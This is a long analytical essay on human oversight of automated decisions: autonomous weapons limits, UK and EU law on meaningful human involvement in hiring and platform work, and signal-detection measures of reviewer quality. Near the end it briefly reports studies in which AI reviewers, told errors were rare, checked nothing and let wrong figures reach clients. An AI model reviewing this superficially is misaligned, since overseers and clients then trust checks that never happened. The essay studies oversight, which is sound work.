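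Whether control in advance is enough depends partly on the type of target. An enemy warship is a military objective by nature and will very probably still be one six hours later, but a soldier's status can change within seconds through injury or surrender. To a weapon's sensors, a soldier putting down a rifle and raising their hands may look much like one preparing to fire. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base may be a lawful target if they do it to help the enemy, but not if they do it for personal gain. As with the two identical transcripts, the right decision can differ even when the data are the same.

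Context matters even for signals that seem obvious. Some states treat a white flag as surrender, while others treat it as a request to negotiate. The ICRC therefore finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which using autonomous weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law.

Landmines are the closest thing to a test of control in advance with no later supervision. The ICRC regards them as unsophisticated autonomous weapons. Someone chooses where to put a mine and what will set it off, then leaves. Mines caused such serious humanitarian harm that states agreed to treaties prohibiting or restricting them. However, a mine can also remain active for years, so this harm is partly evidence for time limits and does not show that every form of control in advance fails.

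Militaries use most other autonomous weapons much more cautiously. They generally target objects such as missiles, radars and warships, and mostly keep the weapons away from civilians. Almost all of these weapons have an operator who watches in real time and can intervene, so their record is weak evidence of how well limits would work without supervision. The ICRC warns that militaries are becoming interested in a wider range of targets and more offensive uses, which could weaken these precautions.

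### Fixed limits or appropriate judgment

The ICRC wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. For other autonomous weapons, the ICRC (2026) proposes limits on target type and on the duration, scale and area of operation. Users could activate these weapons only where no civilians or civilian objects are present, and a person would have to supervise them and be able to deactivate them in time. In an earlier version of the proposal, the ICRC (2022) explained that the limits on time, area and scale are partly meant to allow human judgement about a specific attack. The limits are meant to supplement supervision.

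The United States relies on a more flexible standard. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2023 revision kept this wording from the 2012 version. The think tank CNAS (2023) called the phrase a centrepiece of the American position at the UN.

The Department of Defense also requires a weapon to have performed reliably under realistic conditions. People who authorise or operate it must take appropriate care and follow the law of war.

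| | ICRC proposal | US Directive 3000.09, 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Proposed treaty | National policy |
| Main requirement | Limits on targets, duration, scale, area and situation, plus supervision | A design that allows appropriate human judgment |
| Unpredictable weapons | A ban | Testing for reliability under realistic conditions |
| Mines | Counted as autonomous weapons | Outside the directive |

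A flexible standard can suit different circumstances better than fixed limits. A ship defending itself against missiles in the open sea may need less human judgement about each target than a drone over a town. A six-hour limit might be too long near a fishing fleet and unnecessarily short in an empty stretch of ocean.

But an outsider would struggle to check whether the level of human judgment was "appropriate". An inspector could establish whether a weapon was active for more than six hours, but would have to decide what level of judgment was appropriate before assessing whether there had been enough. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revised directive for not clarifying ambiguities in the old one. According to Liu and Xu, the United States has criticised "meaningful human control" as subjective and ambiguous. That criticism applies at least as well to the United States' own phrase.

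Some writers reject the idea that limits set beforehand can replace a person's involvement during use. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* takes this view and suggests that militaries may need to design and use autonomous weapons at human speed. That would give an operator time to recognise a surrender, but it would be hard to apply to a system that has seconds to stop an incoming missile. Existing missile defences are a partial compromise because they can fire without approval, but an operator watches them and can suspend or cancel an attack.

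Recruiters can apply the same reasoning. Under limits like the ICRC's, the tool could reject people overnight for lacking a required licence, since this is easy to record and unlikely to change by morning. It would hold rejections that depended on a video interview, run for one vacancy at a time, and let someone stop the emails. A policy requiring only "appropriate human judgment" might permit the same arrangement, but it might equally permit the recruiter to set the threshold at 70 and leave the tool unattended.

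### Where the UN talks stand

States have not settled whether control in advance is enough for weapons. The ICRC's statement of 18 November, *Autonomous weapons* (2026), urged them to act immediately to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. The talks ended within days without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked formal negotiations and that the 128 countries involved will keep talking until 2028.

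CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weakened agreement to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia. The agreement leaves open whether any future measures would be legally binding. As the Pentagon pushes to put AI into weapons, Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Existing humanitarian law applies to these weapons, but states have not yet agreed on general limits for how long one may operate or over how large an area.

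## How the law draws the line

Data protection law in Britain and the EU has tests for whether a person was really involved in a decision, and a company that fails one can face a large fine. Britain's ICO addresses targets most directly, in draft guidance on automated decisions published in March 2026. Under the draft, a simple rule that a person sets in advance is a human decision even if a computer applies it, but designing or configuring a system that scores people is not meaningful involvement in its results. A recruiter who sets a cut-off for computer-generated scores falls between these two cases.

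The guidance still appears to be a draft. ICO (2026) consulted on it from 31 March to 29 May. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (2026) announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* that a new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions on 30 September. The regulator's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, lists its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. Rijo (2026) reports in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* that the regulator is also preparing a statutory code on the subject and took evidence on AI agents for it until 20 November. The wording may therefore change, and a court could still read the statute differently.

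### Rules that people set and judgements that systems make

The UK rules on automated decisions apply only when a system makes a decision about a person, the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, and there is no meaningful human involvement. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a system makes a decision only if it evaluates or analyses personal information. When a business chooses which payment cards to accept, the business has made the decision and its system only applies it. In the ICO's contrasting example, a lettings platform does make the decision, because it assesses how risky each person is from their rental history, landlords' ratings and payment behaviour, then automatically allows or blocks a lease.

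The rule "Reject anyone without a driving licence" falls on the same side of the line as the payment-card case if the application form records licences. The cut-off of 70 seems to fall on the other side. Comparing a score with 70 takes no judgement, but the score is itself an evaluation of the applicant, based partly on a computer's rating of an interview. This is an inference from the lettings case, because the draft has no example of a cut-off.

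Some rules are harder to classify. The ICO describes an employer whose clocking-in system flags an employee for being late a certain number of times. An HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning, which the ICO counts as meaningful human involvement. Suppose the employer drops the manager's review and the system sends a warning after the fifth late arrival. If this is a simple rule that a human set, the system has made no decision and the employee gets none of the legal safeguards, even if the clock was wrong. But the ICO treats the original warning as a human decision because the manager reviewed the data, and that review would hardly matter if a human setting the rule were enough. The draft allows for simple rules "in some situations" without explaining how to recognise them.

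The requirement of a significant effect is easier to apply to recruitment. The ICO gives automated recruitment and automatic refusal of online credit as examples of significant effects. A film recommendation is usually too minor. If an organisation cannot confidently tell which people its decisions seriously affect, the ICO says it should apply the safeguards to everyone.

### What counts as meaningful involvement

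If a system does make a significant decision, the next issue is what a person has to do for the decision to be more than solely automated. The ICO's draft expects the person to:

- assess and review the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
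- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The list is not exhaustive, and the reviewer should apply it to every decision. Spot checks are not enough because they miss some decisions. The organisation has to complete the review before it applies the decision to anyone, and it should keep a record of the review.

The ICO's test depends on what the manager does with each case, whereas Baum and Laux distinguish gates from switches by what happens when the manager does nothing. A manager who approves every rejection without reading it is a gate but fails the ICO's test. A manager with a 24-hour veto window is a switch, but could pass by properly assessing every application before the window closes and letting the correct rejections stand.

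Setting a target does not fit easily into the ICO's draft. The draft excludes people who only enter data. It also excludes people who only design or build a system, because they do so long before any real decision and cannot directly alter a specific outcome. A recruiter who picks a cut-off the evening before is much closer to the decision. If the recruiter saw the scores first and chose 70 knowing that it would exclude someone with 69, that choice would directly determine a specific outcome, so the ICO's reason for excluding designers would not apply. The recruiter would still fail the other criteria, having never looked at that candidate's answers.

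The regulator's findings on recruitment are consistent with this. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes tools in which recruiters set the weights for qualities such as adaptability, and the software used them to produce a "fit" score. The ICO still concluded that employers were using such tools to make solely automated decisions. It says that helping to design and configure the scoring models is not enough by itself to count as meaningful human involvement. It also acknowledges that employers may use algorithms to filter people by "predetermined and specific criteria", but does not say whether that filtering is a human decision. The payment-card example suggests that such filtering can be a human decision, at least when the criteria are simple facts.

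### What the regulator found at employers

The ICO based these findings on its work with over 30 employers, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. The employers generally required hiring managers to look at the scores on a dashboard and select people for the next stage by hand. But they could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too much on the scores when there were many applications. The ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at low scorers' results or answers.

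In the ICO's case study, a tool marks each applicant red, amber or green and gives the manager the applicant's answers. The manager is trained to review everyone, but concentrates on the green applicants, may review some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the rejections of red applicants as solely automated, even though the manager clicked to reject them and could have read every answer.

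Two people who apply for the same job can therefore get different kinds of decision. The manager weighs the successful applicant's answers, while the tool in effect rejects the other applicant. This is sensible because the result depends on what happened to each applicant rather than on how the employer describes its process. It also makes compliance harder to prove, since a log would show the same click whether the manager read an applicant's answers or ignored them.

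The problem may be widespread. The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37 per cent automated rejections entirely. Yet the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's likely effects, says that only 1 per cent of UK businesses handling digitised personal data, and 10 per cent of large ones, reported automated decision-making in 2024. The ICO attributes the low figures to many organisations calling their systems "decision support", and infers that many of these systems keep some human involvement. Its own recruitment findings give reason to doubt that inference, since most employers in those findings also called their tools decision support.

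The ICO says employers must either involve a person meaningfully in every decision about a candidate or accept that the decision is automated and apply the legal safeguards. It also expects developers of automated hiring tools to review how they design and market them.

### The 1,000 applicants under the draft

Small changes to the recruiter's process would change its legal status, sometimes for only some of the applicants.

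| Arrangement | Likely status under the UK draft |
|---|---|
| The tool rejects anyone whose form shows no driving licence | A human decision, because the system only applies a simple rule |
| The recruiter sets the weights and the cut-off, and the emails go out overnight | Solely automated |
| A manager properly reviews everyone who scored from 60 to just under 70 before the emails go out | Human involvement for those applicants, but automated rejection for anyone below 60 |
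| A manager reads a random 5 per cent of the rejections | Solely automated for the other 95 per cent |
| A manager reads every file but may disagree with the tool only five times in 100 | Human involvement until the manager has used all five, then probably solely automated |

The last arrangement fails because a manager who has run out of overrides no longer has the authority to change a decision.

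An employer that bought the tool to save time may well choose to apply the safeguards rather than properly review all 1,000 applications. Under Article 22C of the UK GDPR, the safeguards include giving people information about the decision and letting them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The applicant who scored 69 could tell a person that the connection had kept dropping during the interview. This is a benefit, but it comes after the rejection and depends on the applicant guessing what went wrong.

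### From a prohibition to a right of challenge

Classifying a decision as automated has different consequences in Britain and the EU. In the EU, Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the law permits it, or the person has given explicit consent. Even when an exception applies, the organisation must protect people, including by letting them get human intervention and challenge the decision.

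Britain had the same rule until the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D. The Act also put the term "meaningful human involvement" into the statute, in Article 22A. According to Inside Privacy, the ICO describes the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". A British employer that applies the safeguards can therefore usually let the tool reject people by itself.

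The limits are stricter for sensitive information, such as data about health or ethnic origin. A solely automated decision based even partly on such data needs either the person's explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and a basis in contract or law. For example, the ordinary safeguards would not be enough if the tool used an applicant's disclosed speech impairment to adjust the interview score.

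An employer in the EU must first fit one of the three exceptions. Consent is hard to rely on in recruitment because applicants may not feel free to refuse. European data protection regulators endorsed guidelines in 2018 under which automated shortlisting may be necessary when an employer gets tens of thousands of applications and has no other practical way to sift out the irrelevant ones. An employer with 1,000 applications would find this harder to argue, because a small team could read them in a week or two.

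### When the score is already the decision

Article 22 would be easy to avoid if it were enough for a person to give final approval. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered a version of this problem in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. It sold its scores to lenders, and one of them refused a woman a loan. SCHUFA argued that only the lender had made a decision about her.

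The court disagreed. According to a paper from the Dutch parliament, the Staten-Generaal, the court ruled that automatically generating a probability is itself automated decision-making if the decision on a person's application depends mainly on that probability, even if a human takes the final decision. The court was concerned about a gap in protection, because the lender might be unable to explain a score it had not calculated, while the agency could deny having decided anything.

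In the recruitment case, the company supplying the scores could therefore be responsible for an automated decision if the employer relies heavily on them. The ruling is also another reason to doubt that a final human click amounts to meaningful oversight. But it leaves open the hard question of how to treat managers who read each file carefully and still usually reach the same result as the tool. They might be relying mainly on the score, or the score might usually be right.

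In September 2025, Austria's data protection authority ruled that some automated credit-scoring indicators were unlawful under Article 22, and two months later a German court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual calculations, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). British courts may take the EU Court of Justice's *SCHUFA* ruling into account but do not have to follow it, because it came after Britain left the EU.

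### Criteria set in advance and checked case by case

The same court dealt more directly with control in advance in a June 2022 ruling on airline passengers' booking data (C-817/19). EU countries collect this data and compare it with databases and with criteria meant to identify people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. A Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged the system.

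The court allowed the comparisons under strict conditions. Authorities must fix the criteria in advance, which rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention and review. The criteria must also be specific, proportionate and non-discriminatory. A person must check every match individually before the authorities act on it. If the human check and the automated result differ, the human check prevails.

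The error rate helps explain the second requirement. In 2018 and 2019, individual review showed that at least five out of six people the automated comparisons had flagged were incorrect matches. Individual review can clear these people, but it cannot find anyone the criteria missed.

The ruling concerns a particular directive and the large-scale surveillance of travellers, so it does not impose the same conditions on an employer. But it shows that a court can require a person to set the target and still require human review of cases. The recruiter's fixed weights would meet the first requirement, but a language model that applies weights nobody wrote down might not. In either case, a manager would have to read the files to meet the second.

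### Dutch guidance and the tax office

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), has worked on the same problem for several years. Its draft guidance, *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), draws on regulators' guidelines, scientific literature and the few relevant court rulings. The AP published the final version in July 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* reports that assessors must consider all relevant factors, including ones the algorithm did not use.

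This goes a little further than the ICO's criterion, which refers to the data and factors the decision was based on. If the tool scored only the garbled transcript, a manager could arguably meet the ICO's criterion by reading that transcript closely, without consulting the recording or the CV. The difference may be small in practice, since the recruiter in the ICO's own example of good practice also has applicants' CVs.

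The AP has applied its views to the Dutch tax administration, which uses automated tools to select people or tax returns for extra attention. In October 2024 it advised that such selection needs no specific law if, among other conditions, a meaningful human assessment follows (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024). An August 2025 letter, *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), set out what this would require. Any significant effect on a taxpayer must come only after meaningful human intervention, and being selected must not automatically have other significant effects. The administration must also investigate and prevent discrimination, check for it periodically and make the selection sufficiently known to the people concerned.

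The tax administration used more than 100 such tools, the oldest from 1994 or 1995. It reported human intervention for over three-quarters of them and none for almost 15 per cent. The AP did not accept the first figure as proof of compliance and told the administration to check whether the intervention was meaningful. Decisions with meaningful intervention are by definition not fully automated.

The AP also found that staff had based the selection criteria on general experience for 40 per cent of the tools. For nearly 15 per cent, there was no record of how the criteria were chosen, and statistical analysis supported the criteria for fewer than 10 per cent. The AP said that a public body must be able to show beforehand that its criteria are objectively justified, and that experience alone is not enough. Very few of the tools had been tested for bias.

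In the AP's view, a human must review cases meaningfully, and whoever sets the target must have good reasons for it. If the same standard applied to the recruiter, choosing 70 because it sounded rigorous would not meet it.

### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority (AP) fined Uber €824.99 million for making fully automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems had suspended drivers' accounts when they flagged possible fraud or when customer ratings were too low. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, persistently low ratings led to permanent deactivation. The AP also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automation. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, and the AP handled it because Uber's European headquarters are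 in the Netherlands.

The suspected fraud included taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare and accepting trips without intending to complete them. A system has to infer a driver's intentions to reach the second conclusion. The driver might have an innocent explanation, such as a closed road or a passenger who never appeared.

The CNIL, the French regulator, which worked with the AP, explains in *Automated decisions* (2026) that these deactivations counted as automated decisions because no human intervened in the decision-making. The effects were significant because blocked drivers could not take rides or earn money through the platform. Someone at Uber presumably set the minimum rating, but the regulators do not count this as human involvement in their published summaries.

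Uber disputes the decision. According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber says that it never automated permanent deactivations, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that its policies include human review and let drivers dispute suspensions. It also called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, citing 126 drivers deactivated in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and one reason for deactivation, so it does not show how many drivers the system suspended in total.

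Even if Uber is right about permanent deactivations, the finding on temporary suspensions could stand. A chance to dispute a suspension afterwards does not make the original decision a human one. Article 22 requires organisations to offer that chance as one of the safeguards when an exception permits automation. Uber has stopped the practices and appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling. According to a May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land, close to 40 per cent of the €7.1 billion in fines announced under the GDPR had been annulled or were under challenge.

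A company could run a similar system more easily under Britain's current rules, provided it told drivers about the automation and let them contest it. But the AP also found that Uber had not told drivers enough, so the system might have broken the British rules too.

### Systems that someone is able to oversee

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, which include tools for filtering job applications, to design them so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, guard against automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

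Article 14 does not generally require anyone to review each decision. One exception is remote biometric identification, where at least two people usually have to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. A recruitment tool with audio warnings, accessible recordings and a working way to hold the emails could meet the design requirement even if nobody opened the file of the applicant who scored 69. The employer could comply with Article 14 and still break Article 22 of the GDPR.

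A manager who reads every application and decides independently may still satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR, even if the tool is badly designed and gives no warning of its faults. Article 22 covers what the deployer does to a particular person, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act is mostly about what the provider must make possible.

The Act's requirements for high-risk uses such as recruitment were due to apply from August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them to December 2027. From the same date, certain organisations will have to carry out an impact test before they use a high-risk system, according to Monterie (2026) in *AP waarschuwt*. Until then, job applicants in the EU have to rely mainly on the GDPR and on employment and equality law.

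### Decisions about people already at work

The EU's Platform Work Directive sets a stricter rule for people who work through apps. Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or any other equally harmful decision. Uber could not comply by automatically suspending drivers whose ratings fall below a threshold and letting them appeal, because a human must make the decision before it takes effect.

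Under the directive, overseers must also have the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions, and platforms may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. This protection would help overseers who fear having to justify every override. Platforms must also evaluate the effects of their automated systems at least every two years and involve workers' representatives. Under Article 11, workers can ask for a review of a decision and should normally get a reply within two weeks. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

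California's SB 947, from 2026, also concerns workers, specifically automated decisions to discipline or dismiss them. Workers covered by such laws could lose their income, which is usually a more serious harm than losing a chance at an interview. But they have at least dealt with the employer and may have colleagues or a union to help, while a rejected applicant often has no contact with anyone at the company.

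### Where the tests disagree

The same arrangement can pass one legal test and fail another. The answers below are partly interpretation, particularly for simple rules, where no EU ruling has clearly settled the question.

| Arrangement | UK draft guidance | Article 22 of the GDPR | Article 14 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software rejects anyone without a driving licence | A human decision | Unclear, as the text has no exception for simple rules | Probably does not apply, because people wrote all the rules |
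| A tool scores applicants and rejects those below 70 | Solely automated, usually allowed with safeguards | Prohibited unless an exception applies | Allowed if people can effectively oversee the tool |
| A manager reads every file and nearly always follows the score | Human involvement, if the review is genuine | Depends on whether the score mainly determines the outcome | Allowed if people can effectively oversee the tool |
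| An overseer can stop the run but reads no files | Solely automated | Solely automated | May be enough |

The first disagreement is over simple rules. The ICO's payment-card example and the AI Act's definition of an AI system both exclude software that only carries out rules people wrote. This makes sense when the rule is clear and the facts are reliable, because the person who wrote the rule has already decided every case. But it can leave people without protection when the facts are wrong. An applicant whose licence is missing from the record because of a computer error needs human review as much as the applicant with the garbled transcript.

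Uber's rating threshold could be classified either way under the UK draft. A company might argue that "deactivate anyone whose average rating falls below 4.5" is a simple rule, because customers evaluated the driver and the software only calculated an average. The ICO could reply that an average rating is a judgement about the driver's performance, which makes it more like the lettings platform's score than a type of payment card. The Dutch and French regulators treated Uber's deactivations for low ratings as automated decisions. Their approach seems better when someone's income is at stake, because customers can be unfair and an average doesn't show their reasons.

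A second disagreement concerns the manager who reads everything and usually follows the score. The ICO's test is the quality of the manager's review, while the test in *SCHUFA* is how much the result depends on the score. One way to reconcile them is the AP's view that a decision is not fully automated if meaningful human intervention comes between the score and its effect. This works well when the manager has independent information, such as the recording. It is less convincing when the manager has only the score and the transcript it was based on, because even a conscientious review may then amount to following the tool.

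The EU may move closer to Britain's position on whether automation is allowed. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a set of conditions under which organisations may make automated decisions. According to PPC Land, the proposal would let an organisation decide by automated means alone even if a human could have made the decision. The employer with 1,000 applications could then more easily argue that automated shortlisting is necessary, even though a small team could have read them.

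## Measuring oversight and making it work

An employer can pass a legal test for human oversight without knowing whether the manager who checks its screening tool improves the decisions. The manager's override rate is easy to collect, but it does not show whether the manager changed the right decisions.

### Two reviewers with the same override rate

Suppose two managers, Anna and Tom, each review the same 1,000 decisions, 50 of which are wrong. Each overrides 50 decisions, but Anna's overrides correct 40 errors and Tom's correct five.

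| | Anna | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Errors corrected, out of 50 | 40 | 5 |
| Correct decisions overturned, out of 950 | 10 | 45 |
| Hit rate | 80% | 10% |
| False alarm rate | 1.1% | 4.7% |
| Sensitivity index (d′) | 3.15 | 0.39 |
| Wrong decisions after the review | 20 | 90 |

Tom's 50 overrides correct slightly more errors than 50 random overrides would, which is two or three on average. But 90 applicants still get the wrong decision, compared with 50 if Tom had overridden none.

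The hit rate is the share of errors that a reviewer overrides, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct decisions that the reviewer overrides. An employer needs both, because a manager who overrode all 1,000 decisions would have a perfect hit rate.

The sensitivity index combines them. It comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study tasks such as finding a tumour on a scan. Imagine that each file leaves the reviewer with an impression of how suspicious the decision looks. Wrong decisions usually look more suspicious than correct ones, but there is some overlap. The index, d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, so a reviewer who cannot tell the two kinds apart scores 0. The formula is:

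d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 80 per cent becomes 0.84. Anna's score is 0.84 − (−2.31) = 3.15, and Tom's is −1.28 − (−1.67) = 0.39.

Reviewers also differ in their criterion, which is how suspicious a decision has to look before they override it. Suppose Anna grew warier and began overturning 5 per cent of the correct decisions. With the same d′, she would catch about 47 of the 50 errors, seven more than before. But she would also overturn about 47 correct decisions, leaving about 50 wrong decisions, as many as without any review. That might still be worthwhile if a wrongful rejection is much worse than an unnecessary interview.

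### What signal detection has found

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying this theory to overseers who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs. One reason to do so is that measuring accuracy alone can hide a change in how people decide.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people in Britain to judge whether a theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some worked alone, some saw recommendations from an AI system that was right 70 per cent of the time, and one group got tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. Neither accuracy nor d′ (how well people distinguished sets with the theme from sets without it) differed significantly between the groups. But people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was present. People who knew more about the task had a higher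 d′, but their knowledge had no effect on how much evidence they needed.

Benk and Miller call this a hidden bias. That term may be too strong, because people working alone were very reluctant to say yes, and the recommendations moved their criterion closer to neutral. Word puzzles are also very different from job applications. Still, the experiment shows that an employer could introduce a new screen, see no change in accuracy and fail to notice that managers were making different mistakes.

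No single criterion is right for every reviewer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models people deciding whether to take an AI system's advice. Accepting more of it improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person, but can make them worse when the AI is less accurate.

The same trade-off arises when the overseer is an AI system. According to *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), more detailed records of how a recommendation was produced make language models more likely to reject it, including when it is correct. An organisation that counted only the errors the models caught could mistake the extra rejections for better oversight.

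### Planting errors

Calculating d′ requires knowing which decisions are wrong, and nobody knows this in daily work. One solution, recommended by Gan and Gan (2026) in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, is to take verified cases that the reviewers have not seen, add known errors of a specified kind, and count false alarms as well as misses. For example, the employer could add made-up applications containing garbled transcripts to a manager's files, as long as it removed them before they affected any real applicant's chances.

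The test has to be fairly large. In Gan and Gan's example, a test with 100 flawed cases and 100 clean ones measures d′ with a standard error of about 0.25. That is easily enough to tell Anna from Tom, but not to detect a slight decline in Anna's performance. Using 400 clean cases would cut the standard error to 0.16. In a small test, a reviewer may find every planted error, which makes d′ infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes a standard correction that adds half a case to each count, so five hits out of five become 5.5 out of 6, or 92 per cent.

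A good score applies only to the kinds of error tested. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) planted wrong figures in business briefs for AI reviewers to find. The reviewers caught 89 per cent of the errors that left a duplicate figure in the draft, but only 44 to 67 per cent of the other kinds.

Omissions are especially hard to catch. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71, and together they caught 93. The seven that every system missed were places where Litvak had deleted information. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), on AI in legal work, explains that nothing in a document shows what is missing, so a reviewer can find it only by redoing the work.

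If the recruitment software drops a sentence from an applicant's answer, the transcript may still read well. A manager could therefore spot every garbled transcript in a test but miss this fault unless they played the recording. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) tested 20 people with eight planted defects, three of which posed a similar difficulty because they could be detected only by checking a claim against the evidence.

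Planted errors are also usually more common than real ones. If half the files in a test are faulty, the manager will expect faults, so the test may overstate the share the manager catches in an ordinary week, when faults are rare.

### Time, overrides and complaints

A very short review time can show that a check did not happen. A manager who closes a file after 20 seconds has not listened to a ten-minute interview. But a longer review is not necessarily better. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who explored the evidence without a recommendation were no more accurate than those who saw only a recommendation, although they took 48.5 seconds per decision compared with 28.9.

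A quick review can also be a sign that the reviewer trusts the tool too much. *Counting the Bandages* reports a test in which AI reviewers were told that 3 per cent of drafts contained errors, when the true figure was 30 per cent. They looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and wrong figures reached the client in 22.5 per cent of briefs. When they knew the true rate, they always looked something up, and no wrong figures got through. People may not respond to the same degree, but an employer that tells its managers the tool is nearly perfect gives them a reason not to play the recording.

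*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes comparing the override rate with the system's measured error rate, and treats someone who never overrides a system with known errors as not reviewing it. This is reasonable over thousands of files but unfair over 50, because a tool that is wrong 2 per cent of the time has a 36 per cent chance of making no errors in 50 files. The paper also suggests that reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the system's, so that an employer can track how often the two disagree.

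The number of complaints is also a poor measure. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that people may stay silent because they do not know the procedure or fear the consequences. It recommends testing whether people can use the complaints process and whether someone new re-examines the case.

### Harm with and without the overseer

Gaube and colleagues consider oversight effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe. Measuring this directly means estimating what would have happened without the overseer.

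*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines whether bail judges in a large American city reduced misconduct by overriding an algorithm's recommendations to release or detain defendants. Misconduct meant failing to appear in court or being arrested again. But nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released.

The researchers estimated how defendants detained by stricter judges would have behaved if released. They could do this because courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges released more people than others. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge would not look less skilled just for preferring to release more people.

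On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 per cent would have done better by overriding at random. But 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm.

The better and worse judges had similar amounts of experience and overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for similar defendants, so override rates could not be used to identify the better judges. The two groups seemed to differ in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the worse judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

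An employer would struggle to copy this study because employers never learn how rejected applicants would have done the job. It could interview a few rejected applicants at random to estimate how many were suitable, but interviews take time and are also an imperfect measure. Angelova and colleagues also cite a study in which hiring managers who overrode more often ended up with worse hires.

After a glitch led a tool at a child welfare hotline to show staff some incorrect risk scores, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova compared how staff responded to correct and incorrect scores. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong.

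### Testing the person who sets the target

The recruiter who chose the cut-off reviewed no cases and so has no hit rate. A close match between output and target, which alignment error measures for generated images, is mainly evidence about the system. Baum and Laux's conditions for control in advance suggest two better tests: whether a person can inspect the results and whether they can revise the setting.

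An employer could check whether the recruiter can predict the effect of a change. Before lowering the cut-off from 70 to 65, the recruiter writes down how many more applicants will pass and which ones. The employer then reruns the tool on past applications. A recruiter who predicts 60 more passes and gets 58 understands how the cut-off affects the number of passes. But the recruiter might also expect the change to help applicants whose interview transcripts were garbled. The interview counts for 20 per cent of the total score, so a fault that takes 30 points off the interview score takes six off the total. An applicant who should have scored 70 would get 64 and still fail.

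The employer could also track how many reported faults led someone to change a setting, how long each change took, whether the fault came back and whether anyone reopened the affected cases. Frequent changes are not good in themselves. For example, a recruiter who responds to bad audio by lowering the cut-off for everyone lets in more unsuitable people and does not fix the audio.

Guidance on oversight focuses more on people who review cases. For example, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which regulates how EU institutions handle personal data, concentrates on real-time oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) because it lets a person intervene before an output takes effect.

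### Three layers of oversight

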